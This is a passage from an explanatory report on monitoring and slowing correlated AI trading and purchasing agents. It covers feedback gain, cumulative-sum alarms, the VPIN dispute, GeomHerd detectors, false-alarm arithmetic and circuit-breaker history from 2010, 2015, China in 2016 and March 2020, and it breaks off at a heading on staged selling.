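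A high ratio on one day might only mean that one supplier made a very good offer. The scenario becomes a more likely explanation if the ratio stays high for several weeks while the destination keeps changing, and each destination raises its price soon after the customers arrive. Price cycles alone would be weak evidence, since petrol prices in some places already repeatedly jump and then slowly fall. Each supplier knows only its own arrivals and departures, so the monitor would need figures from all of them or from a central register of customers.

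### How little is known about agents in use

The German petrol study is the strongest field evidence on pricing, but the software it covers predates language-model agents. The language-model results come from simulated markets with a few sellers, though real sellers are beginning to use similar tools. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares price changes for a person to approve. It isn't clear how often people reject those changes, or whether rivals' systems have begun to change prices together.

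There is much less evidence on purchasing agents. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate of just over $3 million in transactions between agents on one blockchain platform, but caution that nobody has audited it. There seems to be no published measurement of how closely the orders of deployed purchasing agents coincide, so the figures for the forty manufacturers and the forty shops are only illustrations.

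Consumer payments may produce the first usable data. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets customers of two banks authorize an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks on both sides of the payment can tell when an agent made the purchase, so they could count agents' purchases separately and check whether those purchases cluster more than people's do. Factories' orders for parts mostly don't go through card networks. A large distributor could run the same test on its own order book, but only if its customers marked which orders came from agents.

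## Setting an alarm that fires early enough and not too often

Even when a monitor can measure synchronized behavior, someone has to decide how much of it should trigger an alarm. A low threshold gives people more time to act, but it also interrupts them on many days when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a supplier tests an alarm on 250 days of past orders. On 10 of those days, customers' agents rushed to buy. The alarm fired before 8 of the rushes and on 24 of the 240 quiet days.

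| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of events that the alarm caught | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of uneventful periods in which it fired | 24 of 240, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that came before a real event | 8 of 32, or 25% |
| Lead time | Interval between an alarm and the event | Known only for the 8 rushes it caught |

Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. An alarm that fires every morning has perfect recall and a long lead time but is useless. An alarm that caught only one rush, three hours early, has a median lead time of three hours, however many others it missed.

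### How feedback multiplies the first move

How much time an alarm must give depends on how a cascade grows, and that depends on the feedback gain, κ. If an outside shock moves the price by Δ, agents' reactions move it by a further κΔ, their reactions to that move add κ²Δ, and so on:

total = Δ + κΔ + κ²Δ + …

Everything after the first term equals κ times the total, so total = Δ + κ × total. Therefore:

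total = Δ / (1 − κ)

Kohli checked the formula by simulating the rounds one at a time. A gain of 0.5 multiplied the first move by 2.00, and a gain of 0.95 multiplied it by 19.89, where the formula gives 20.

Kohli also derives the gain from the agents' own rules. Suppose an agent manages $100, has a rule not to fall below $80, and keeps three times the difference, or $60, in shares. If shares fall by 1 percent, the agent loses $0.60. The difference shrinks to $19.40, and the target for shares falls to $58.20. The agent still holds $59.40 in shares, so it sells $1.20, or 1.2 percent of the money it manages.

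If such agents manage 5 percent of the market's wealth, together they sell 0.06 percent of it. If selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 5 percent, these sales lower prices by another 0.3 percent, so κ is 0.3 and the total fall is 1.4 percent. Tripling the agents' share to 15 percent raises κ to 0.9, and the same shock then produces a fall of 10 percent. A runaway begins at a share of 16.7 percent.

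A higher gain also makes the cascade last longer. With κ at 0.5, 94 percent of the total move is complete after four rounds. With κ at 0.95, only 40 percent is complete after ten rounds, so an alarm that fires by then could still prevent most of the damage. Depending on the agents, a round may last seconds, as in a futures market, or a week, as in purchasing.

An alarm could sound when a continuous estimate of the gain gets close to 1, but it is uncertain whether it would sound early enough. Filimonov and Sornette suggested using a similar measure, their branching ratio (the share of price changes that earlier ones triggered), as a precursor of flash crashes. They noted that the rate of trading alone would not have predicted the jump in activity on 6 May 2010. *Modeling bid and ask price dynamics with an extended Hawkes process* (2022) fitted a related model to individual shares. For IBM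 and Amazon, the measures of self-excitation rose right after the crash and peaked the next day, too late for a warning.

### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm fires when a single reading passes a threshold. It works well for sudden rushes but badly for slow ones, in which no single reading looks extreme. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k)

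Here x is the latest reading, μ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm fires when the sum, S, exceeds a limit, h. S can't fall below zero, so low readings in a quiet month don't hide a later rise.

The 200 purchasing agents place an average of 20 orders an hour, with a standard deviation of 4.2 if they are independent. The supplier sets k to 2 and h to 16.

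| Hour | Orders | Orders minus 22 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | +2 | 5 |
| 5 | 27 | +5 | 10 |
| 6 | 26 | +4 | 14 |
| 7 | 25 | +3 | 17 |

The alarm fires in hour 7, the fifth busy hour in a row. A threshold three standard deviations above average would be about 33 orders, and no hour comes near it.

Yang and colleagues note that a simple threshold takes 44 periods on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while a cumulative sum takes about 10. In their own test on a slowly rising signal, the median delay was 49 steps for the threshold and 28 for the cumulative sum. The advantage is smaller in this test, but the comparison is fairer because both alarms were set to a false alarm rate of about 10 percent.

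To choose these settings, the supplier needs to know how much orders normally vary. With independent agents, this alarm would go off by chance every week or two. If the agents have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is 14, and the same settings would produce several false alarms a day.

The normal average also changes as agents learn and firms update them. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of agents that learn from one another. An alarm with a fixed baseline kept going off during ordinary learning. When the baseline followed recent behavior, these false alarms mostly stopped, but an agent that turned hostile slowly enough could go unnoticed because the baseline moved with it. The same would happen if thousands of agents gradually became more alike. A monitor could keep both baselines, using the moving one for daily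 alarms and the fixed one to check occasionally how far the population has drifted.

How quickly agents synchronize also affects whether an alarm fires. When Yang and colleagues took settings tuned for a simulated market and applied them to a simulation of flocking particles, the alarm did not fire in any of 100 runs. The flock formed within about 50 steps, while herding in the market took 200 to 300.

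### Slow recovery before a tipping point

A system often recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, the level at which a small push sets off a large change. It also fluctuates more. Both effects follow from feedback. Suppose that each period's deviation from normal is a fraction κ of the last one plus a new random disturbance:

deviation now = κ × previous deviation + new disturbance

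If the disturbances are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the deviation is σ² / (1 − κ²).

| κ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Share of a disturbance left after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 60% |

Rising variance is ambiguous, because bigger news also makes prices and orders vary more. Slow recovery is better evidence of feedback, because in this model the correlation between one period's deviation and the next is κ, however large the disturbances are. But when κ is 0.5, estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 75 periods, or three and a half months of daily trading data.

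These signals also appear only when the system approaches a cascade gradually. Shared stop-losses add no feedback until prices reach them, so they cause no slowing beforehand. A false headline that reaches every agent at once also gives no statistical warning.

In Kohli's simulations, watching volatility would have revealed almost nothing. The market's annual volatility was 19.5 percent without AI agents and 19.7 percent when agents held 15 percent of the market, but at that share their trading pushed the market down by at least 2.2 percent in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods.

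### VPIN, an alarm fitted to one crash

The best-known early alarm for trading is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. Six months after the 2010 Flash Crash, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara presented it as a warning sign in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010). They also proposed a futures contract tied to VPIN, so that market makers could manage their risk instead of withdrawing from the market.

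To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, such as 40,000 E-mini contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume, and compares the volume initiated by buyers with the volume initiated by sellers in each bucket. If the split is 28,000 to 12,000, the imbalance is 16,000 out of 40,000, or 40 percent. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent buckets. A high value is supposed to mean that traders with better information are all on one side, so whoever trades with them is likely to lose money.

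Easley and colleagues reported that by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the large sale began, VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-mini's history. According to the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, regulators were considering using VPIN to trigger a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade since January 2008 and could not confirm that it had reached a record high before the crash. VPIN was high just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days, about once a month. It set its record only after the crash.

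They also argued that VPIN partly measures how busy the market is. The original method counts a whole minute's trading as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. A bucket contains 20 minutes of trading at 2,000 contracts a minute but only five at 8,000, and rises and falls cancel out less over fewer minutes. Even if each minute is equally likely to count as buying or selling, the average imbalance is 18 percent over 20 minutes and 38 percent over five. VPIN therefore rises with trading volume, even if buying and selling are no less balanced than before.

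In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) found that VPIN, a measure of the imbalance between buying and selling, was a useful indicator of short-term volatility. They introduced a new way to infer that imbalance from the size of price changes. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) pointed out in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* that turbulent periods tend to follow turbulent periods, so almost anything calculated from recent price changes will predict volatility. Once they accounted for recent volatility, VPIN did not improve the predictions.

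#### What counts as a false positive

In *A big data approach to analyzing market volatility* (2013), Wu, Bethel and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested VPIN on many futures contracts. They tried 16,000 combinations of settings and raised its accuracy, the share of very high readings followed by above-average volatility, from 80 to 93 percent.

These researchers called the remaining 7 percent the false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of quiet periods with an alarm. They also predicted above-average volatility, which occurs on a large fraction of days, whereas crashes are rare. Andersen and Bondarenko ran a similar test on the S&P 500 using only the current day's volatility. Every time it was in its top 5 percent, later volatility was above average. They studied one market rather than many, and acknowledged that the laboratory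 may have had a harder task.

VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so an alarm set at the top 1 percent of readings can fire on more than 1 percent of days. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the newer version reached this level on 3 percent of days, or about eight days a year. It reached the top 10 percent, the level Easley and colleagues had used to illustrate a rule for halting trading, on 16 percent of days.

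#### The reply

In their rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) said their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, the three also argued that isolated higher readings did not matter, because VPIN had stayed extremely high for more than an hour before the crash. But Andersen and Bondarenko calculated that the original version of VPIN had stayed at least as high as it did in that hour on 39 earlier days, and the newer version on 131.

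The complaint about methodology is hard to accept, because the critics tested both published versions and got details of the newer one with help from the journal's editors. But Song, Wu and Simon, who regard VPIN as a leading indicator, report that its false positive rate depends heavily on its settings. In October 2026, *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* still described the question as disputed.

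An alarm designed after a single crash can look good by chance. On any given day, including the day of the crash, an indicator with no predictive value has a 4.3 percent chance of being in the top 4.3 percent of its own readings. Anyone who tries 100 unrelated indicators of this kind should expect about four to look as impressive as VPIN did on 6 May. The only protection is to fix the alarm's settings, then test it on events that weren't used to choose them.

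### GeomHerd and its long lead times

*GeomHerd*, the network method of Yang and colleagues, uses agents' actions rather than prices, which should allow earlier warnings. The researchers tested it on 400 runs of a simulated market, including 240 in which they made traders follow their neighbors strongly enough to herd and 160 in which they did not.

The method links agents that often act alike, then calculates a "curvature" for each link:

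curvature = 1 − (cost of turning one agent's neighborhood into the other's) / (length of the link)

A link's curvature is positive when the two agents it connects share most of their neighbors, as in a tight cluster, and negative when the link bridges two clusters. The main detector is a cumulative-sum alarm on the average of the positive curvatures.

The abstract reports a median lead of 272 steps, measured at a loose setting where the alarm fired in 52 percent of herding runs and 76 percent of quiet ones. At the stricter setting the researchers used for most comparisons, it fired in 4 percent of herding runs and 7 percent of quiet ones. The alarm was more likely to fire in a quiet run than in a herding run at all 25 settings they tried.

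The researchers also report AUROC, a ranking score. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen herding run higher than a randomly chosen quiet run, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

| Detector | Herding runs flagged | Quiet runs flagged | Ranking score | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeomHerd, strict | 4% | 7% | 0.48 | 178 |
| GeomHerd, loose | 52% | 76% | Not reported | 272 |
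| Spread of returns (CSAD) | 100% | 68% | 0.75 | 180 |
| CSAD with a price network | 85% | 23% | 0.80 | −42 |
| Counts of buyers and sellers | 100% | 100% | 0.48 | 355 |

The count of buyers and sellers gave the earliest warning of herding, but it fired in every run, whether or not herding followed. An alarm that nearly always fires can easily give early warning.

Yang and colleagues reply that the score is near 0.5 because the strict alarm rarely fires, not because the detector fails, and that the detector should be judged by its lead time when the alarm does fire. They recommend the loose setting when missing a cascade would be worse than acting on a false alarm. They are partly right about the score, since a detector that gives most runs no score can't rank them. But the rarity of alarms doesn't explain why quiet runs set off the alarm more often than runs with herding at all 25 settings.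 Lead time is also useful only if herding is more likely when the alarm has fired. At the loose setting, herding occurred in about 51 percent of the runs with an alarm, compared with 60 percent of all runs.

A second GeomHerd detector, which counts the bridges between clusters, caught 65 percent of herding runs with a median lead of 318 steps. It also fired in 81 percent of quiet runs. Its ranking score was 0.80, so its readings may contain more information than its alarm rule uses. But the researchers generated the quiet runs for this test separately, and differences between the two sets of runs could have raised the score.

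The detector that best separated the two kinds of run used prices, combining CSAD with a network of price correlations. But its median lead was −42, so at least half its alarms came after herding had set in. If only timely alarms counted, its recall would be at most 43 percent.

In GeomHerd, the variety of agents' actions began to shrink about 15 steps before curvature changed, so it may still be a useful signal. A monitor can express this variety as the number of equally common actions that would be just as varied. If agents buy, hold and sell equally often, the number is 3, but if 90 percent sell and the rest split evenly between buying and holding, it is about 1.5. This number is much easier to calculate than curvature, but nobody has yet reported how often it would cause false alarms.

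### What predicted losses in Kohli's simulation

A monitor can also estimate how badly a market would react to a shock, without trying to predict when one will come. Kohli's fragility index does this:

index = Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ)

Y measures how strongly orders move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the typical daily variation in agents' net orders as a share of trading volume. If Y is 1, σ is 1.2 percent and q is 4 percent, the index is 0.24 percent without feedback. Kohli estimates κ by measuring how much prices respond to agents' orders and how much agents' orders respond to the previous day's price change, then multiplying the two.

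Kohli tested the index on the same 240 simulated economies in which the correlation between agents' orders had predicted almost nothing. Each ran for five years with 2,000 agents, but the agents' market share, models and risk rules varied between economies. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict tail loss in the second half. Tail loss is how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80.

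| Measure | Variation in later tail losses explained |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Index without the feedback term | 56% |
| Variability of agents' total orders | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation between agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation between agents' orders | 1% |
| Concentration among model providers | None |

The feedback term added nothing because the gain was small. In one extreme version, where all agents followed automatic risk rules and held 20 percent of the market, Kohli estimated the gain at just 0.06, which would raise the index by 6 percent. The simulated market also limits cascades, because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Real markets may limit them less. In another version, other traders withdrew under stress, so agents' orders could move prices up to three times as far as usual, and one of three economies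 went into a runaway. Feedback is still worth measuring, because the simulations in which it was harmless were designed to contain it.

The result for the index itself also has weaknesses. Its formula comes from the same law of price impact that Kohli built into the simulation, so it might fit a real market less well. The average forecast error was 0.39 percentage points, compared with a typical tail loss of 0.87 percent. The index gives no lead time, because it covers the next two and a half years as a whole.

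#### Are correlation audits worthwhile?

Ross and colleagues call for "population-level correlation audits" alongside tests of individual models. Going by Kohli's figures, such audits would seem to be a waste of time. In the economies those figures cover, tail losses even tended to be smaller when views were more similar.

The two simulations differ in what agents can buy. Ross and colleagues' market has a single share, so when all the agents turn pessimistic, they sell that share, which is the whole market. Kohli's has 20 shares, and agents that dislike one mostly buy another. Their shared views lead them to buy the same shares without causing a market-wide fall. In Kohli's model, market-wide falls come mainly from automatic risk rules that make many agents reduce their holdings at once.

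Correlation also ignores the size of agents' trades, and in Kohli's economies agents held anywhere from 0.5 to 15 percent of the market.

Audits still help with shared errors, because they could reveal whether an error in one model is likely to appear in others. When one provider served 80 percent of the agents and Kohli fed those agents false information, prices fell by up to 1.05 percent. When ten providers had equal shares and one provider's agents received the same false information, prices fell by 0.19 percent. A monitor therefore needs audits to learn what agents have in common, and measures of their total orders to learn whether what they share is enough to move the market.

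### Why most alarms would be false

Cascades are rare, so even a good alarm will mostly give false warnings. In the GeomHerd tests, the best price-based detector had a recall of 85 percent and a false alarm rate of 23 percent. Those rates are per simulated run, but suppose an alarm achieved them per day in a market with one cascade in 250 trading days.

On average, it would catch 0.85 cascades a year. It would also fire on 23 percent of the other 249 days, or about 57 times. Its precision would be:

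0.85 / (0.85 + 57.3) = 1.5 percent

In the simulations, the same detector had a precision of 85 percent, because 60 percent of the runs involved herding. Herding is much rarer in daily use, so the detector's alarms would be far less reliable there.

| False alarm rate per day | Alarms per year | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 58 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 13 | 6% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 25% |
| 0.34% | 1.7 | 50% |

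Checking more often produces more false alarms. An alarm with a false alarm rate of 1 percent per check, run every minute of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, would produce about four.

It is also hard to prove that an alarm is good enough. A year without a false alarm is still consistent with a daily false-alarm rate of about 1.2 percent, and at that rate most alarms would be false. Recall is even harder to establish. An alarm that catches only 40 percent of cascades still has a 6 percent chance of catching three in a row, so catching the three disruptions of 2007, 2010 and 2014 would be fairly weak evidence of high recall.

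An alarm with low precision can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. At 1.5 percent precision, a response is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real cascade is more than about 68 times the harm it causes each time it is used. Recording orders in more detail for an hour might easily meet that test, but halting a market probably would not.

### Alarms in stages

Operators can keep a sensitive alarm and still avoid most needless interventions by requiring more evidence for more disruptive responses. Suppose the first alarm works as above, and two further checks each confirm 90 percent of real cascades and wrongly confirm 5 percent of false alarms.

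| Stage | Alarms per year | Share that are true | Cascades still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 58 | 1.5% | 85% |
| After the second check | 3.6 | 21% | 77% |
| After the third check | 0.8 | 83% | 69% |

The first alarm might track the cumulative sum of orders in the same direction, and it would trigger only more detailed recording. The second check might test whether agents without the relevant news feed are also acting, which would suggest that the agents are reacting to each other. In that case, a person could call the largest deployers and ask the model provider about recent updates. The third check might compare the agents' combined orders with what the market can absorb. The monitor would wait until after this check to alert whoever has the authority to slow the agents down.

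These figures hold only if the checks fail for different reasons. If all three respond to volatility, one turbulent day will set off all of them. If the second check let through half the false alarms instead of 5 percent, true alarms would make up under 3 percent of those remaining after it, rather than 21 percent. Combining orders, prices and agents' records is therefore likely to work better than combining three statistics calculated from the same prices.

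Each check also uses up lead time. In the Flash Crash, about thirteen minutes passed between the start of the large sale and the pause in trading, so three five-minute checks run one after another would have finished too late. Computers would have to run them in parallel, and calls to deployers would have to wait until afterward. Purchasing allows more time. If the forty manufacturers' supplier updates its quoted delivery time once a day, the supplier could complete all three checks between the first and second rounds of orders.

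## Stopping or slowing agents once an alarm sounds

Stock exchanges have the most experience interrupting waves of selling. US exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 percent in one day, and have revised the rules several times since. Whoever designs a circuit breaker has to decide what triggers it, whom it covers, how long it lasts and how activity restarts.

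| Circuit breaker | Trigger | Coverage | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20% from the previous day's close | All US shares and share options | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Auction in each share on its main exchange |
| US price band | Price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | One share or fund | Until the main exchange reopens trading | Auction on that exchange |
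| E-mini pause, May 2010 | Very rapid fall in the contract's price | One futures contract | Five seconds | Automatic |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 share index falls 5 or 7% | The stock market | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 7% | Automatic after 15 minutes |

### Choosing a trigger

The US thresholds came from trial and error. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms, the first market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, after the Dow had fallen 350 points, or only 4.5 percent. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes after it resumed, prices fell to the next threshold, which closed the market for the day.

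The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the 2010 Flash Crash the market fell about 9 percent, so trading in shares continued. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Under the present thresholds, which date from 2012, the 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

A market-wide trigger can miss a collapse in one company's shares, so the exchanges added price bands for single stocks after 2010. Under NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a central processor calculates a share's average price over the past five minutes and sets a band around it. If the band is 5 percent on each side, a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95. If sellers are still waiting at $95 after 15 seconds, the main exchange pauses trading in that share.

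Because the band follows the price, a steady fall may never trigger a pause. A share that loses 1 percent a minute would usually be only about 3 percent below its recent average, and it could lose 18 percent in 20 minutes without triggering a pause. The market-wide halt is based on the fall from the previous day's close, so slow falls can trigger it.

### Coverage and length

In May 2010, CME's software paused trading for five seconds, but only in the E-mini futures contract. The futures price then began to recover, while individual shares kept falling for many minutes. The pause may not have caused the recovery, since buyers may have been about to return anyway.

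A five-second pause is long for a high-frequency program but may be too short for an agent that consults a language model. If the model takes ten seconds to respond, the agent will still be acting on what it read before the pause. For the forty purchasing agents, a useful pause might last a day.

The market-wide halt and the price bands apply only during regular trading hours, while software can trade all night. NYSE Arca, a US exchange, was due to start 23-hour trading on 6 December 2026 under temporary safeguards, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). Clancy (2026) reported in *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading* that questions about circuit breakers remained open in May. The New York Stock Exchange plans its own overnight session with 20 percent price limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading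 with 20% price limits* (2026).

### August 2015: more than a thousand separate halts

On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, many US shares and funds fell sharply at the opening. Exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share, were affected most. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, explained in a speech quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that this requires a working market in the holdings.

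That morning many holdings had no current price on their main exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study. Traders who couldn't value a fund's holdings had good reason to bid low for the fund or stop quoting. The fund's price then hit its band, and trading paused. When trading resumed, the holdings could still be hard to value, so the price could hit the band again.

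The price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). One financial adviser had set stop-loss orders to sell his clients' funds after a 15 percent fall, but the orders executed at losses of about 30 percent.

Trading in some funds paused repeatedly. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds with traded options. Trading paused at least once in 90 of them, more than four times in 50, and 11 times in one. Options on the paused funds also went longer without firm quotes, even not counting the pauses themselves.

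One morning, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size in two funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in a third fund paused twice, and between the pauses its gap reached more than 250 times the usual size. Because all three funds track the same index, late openings can't fully explain the difference. But the analysis was exploratory and did not establish whether the pauses caused the poor trading or resulted from it.

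The market-wide halt never triggered because the official S&P 500 calculation used Friday's closing price for every share that had not yet opened on its main exchange. The index showed a 5.2 percent fall, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8 percent. A circuit breaker for agents could fail in the same way if some platforms report their orders late.

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that stopping trading had worked but restarting it had not. Exchanges held different kinds of auction and disagreed about what to do with orders already waiting. ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than its members' funds, but the SEC approved a common restart procedure in January 2017. Under the order in the Federal Register (2017), a pause lasts until the share's main exchange reopens trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes. According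 to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*, the main exchange can extend the pause if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within a set range.

Allowing exchanges to extend the auction probably helped. After the market-wide halts of March 2020, trading in funds listed on exchanges that could do this was less likely to pause again within half an hour than trading in other funds.

### China's four days, and the magnet effect

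China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. After trading resumed, the index took seven minutes to reach a 7 percent loss, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

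The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the 5 percent halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew they had to do so before the market fell another two points. Such a rush to sell before a halt is called the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price toward it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that this can happen even when every investor is rational about the halt. In its model, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy extra shares. Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and own 90 percent of the market's wealth, while pessimists value it at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is close to the wealth-weighted average of $99.

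Optimists can safely carry debt as long as they can sell a few shares whenever the price slips. Once the market closes they can't sell, and bad news before it reopens could leave them unable to repay. So they must clear their debts before a closure by selling shares to pessimists, who will pay only $90. The closure itself lowers the price by $9. Optimists can foresee this, so they start selling as the price nears the threshold, which makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach it.

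The effect is larger when pessimists are few. If they owned half the wealth, the price would start at $95 and fall only $5. The model also implies that prices will reach a circuit breaker's threshold more often once the breaker exists, so a regulator who relies on earlier records may set the threshold too tight.

In this model the market stays closed until the end of the trading period, as it did at China's 7 percent threshold. A 15-minute halt should frighten borrowers less. The 2017 model also leaves out the market failures that halts are meant to correct, so it was bound to find mainly harms. The published version, also titled *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), reports supporting evidence from market data. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a halt can help investors overall if their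 trading is mostly irrational speculation but harm them if they trade mostly to share risk.

Other evidence for the magnet effect is suggestive. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their own upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull toward those limits was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 percent of triggering a market-wide halt. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the January 2016 halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility.

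### What March 2020 showed

The US thresholds got their first real test early in the Covid pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within two weeks and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
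| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but the decline never reached 13 percent. On 11 March, the index fell 6.1 percent and then rebounded before reaching the first threshold of 7 percent. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the thresholds had not drawn prices toward them. One of its members had served on a panel that in 2016 wanted to raise the first threshold to 10 percent because of China's experience, but now agreed to leave it at 7 percent. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, likewise found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

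Exchanges have an interest in defending their own safeguards. The four days are also a weak test, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, and left little time for a rush to build. Prices approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March.

These results are compatible with a magnet effect in China. US traders facing the 7 percent threshold knew they could sell again in 15 minutes, while Chinese traders facing theirs would have to wait until the next day. US markets have never hit their 20 percent threshold, which would also close them for the day.

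*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading at a set level of volatility rather than at a set price, which weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model.

The Working Group also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, since quotes became steadier after each one. It could not compare those days with similar days without halts, so the quotes might have steadied anyway.

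The halts showed how hard it is to stop linked markets at the same moment. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, but options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began. CME stopped its futures by hand after its staff heard about the halts on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the gaps. CME has since agreed to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so traders have a price to go by when the share auctions begin.

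### Slowing agents before prices fall

Price-triggered halts come late because the price has to fall first. Deployers and platforms can also make agents less likely to act in the same minute.

An order-rate limit caps how much an agent may do in a given time. A cap on the number of orders would stop a faulty program that sends thousands of small ones, but not a single enormous order, so a platform needs to cap size too. Individual caps can still allow a large total. If 10,000 agents may each sell 100 shares a minute, together they can sell a million shares a minute. A cap set as a percentage of current trading volume loosens in a panic because volume rises, as happened with the selling algorithm's 9 percent rule in 2010, so it is safer to base the cap on normal volume.

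Random delays are common in computing, where they prevent retry storms. When a busy server fails, thousands of programs detect the failure at once. If each retries after exactly ten seconds, their requests arrive together and overload the server again. Engineers therefore make each program wait a random time, chosen from a range that widens after each failed attempt. If a thousand programs retry at random times over 20 seconds, the server receives about 50 requests a second instead of a thousand at once.

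Suppose each of the forty purchasing agents waits a random time of up to five days after reading about the port closure, then checks the report again before ordering. If the news service withdraws the report after one day, about eight agents will have placed their extra orders, and the supplier will receive orders for about 32,000 extra units instead of 160,000. If the port really is closed, all forty will still order, so the delay spreads the orders over several days but doesn't reduce their total. Each firm also has a reason to avoid the delay, since its rivals might get the parts first. A supplier could remove the advantage of ordering early by treating all orders received in the same week equally.

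#### How far apart must thresholds be?

If fifty funds all sell once the price has fallen 5 percent, and each sale lowers it by another 0.1 percentage points, the price ends up 10 percent down. The funds could use different thresholds instead.

If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 3 and 13 percent, each further percentage point of decline makes five funds sell, which lowers the price by half a point, so the feedback gain is 0.5. After a 5 percent shock, 20 funds sell and the total fall is 7 percent. But smaller shocks now cause some selling. A 4.9 percent shock, which would have triggered no sales under the shared threshold, now leads to a total fall of 6.8 percent.

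A narrow spread of thresholds can be worse than no spread. If the thresholds lie between 4 and 6 percent, each point of decline makes 25 funds sell, and the gain is 2.5. A 4.1 percent shock then triggers one fund after another until all fifty have sold and the price has fallen 9.1 percent in total. In this example, the gain stays below 1 only if the thresholds cover more than five percentage points.

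#### Selling in stages

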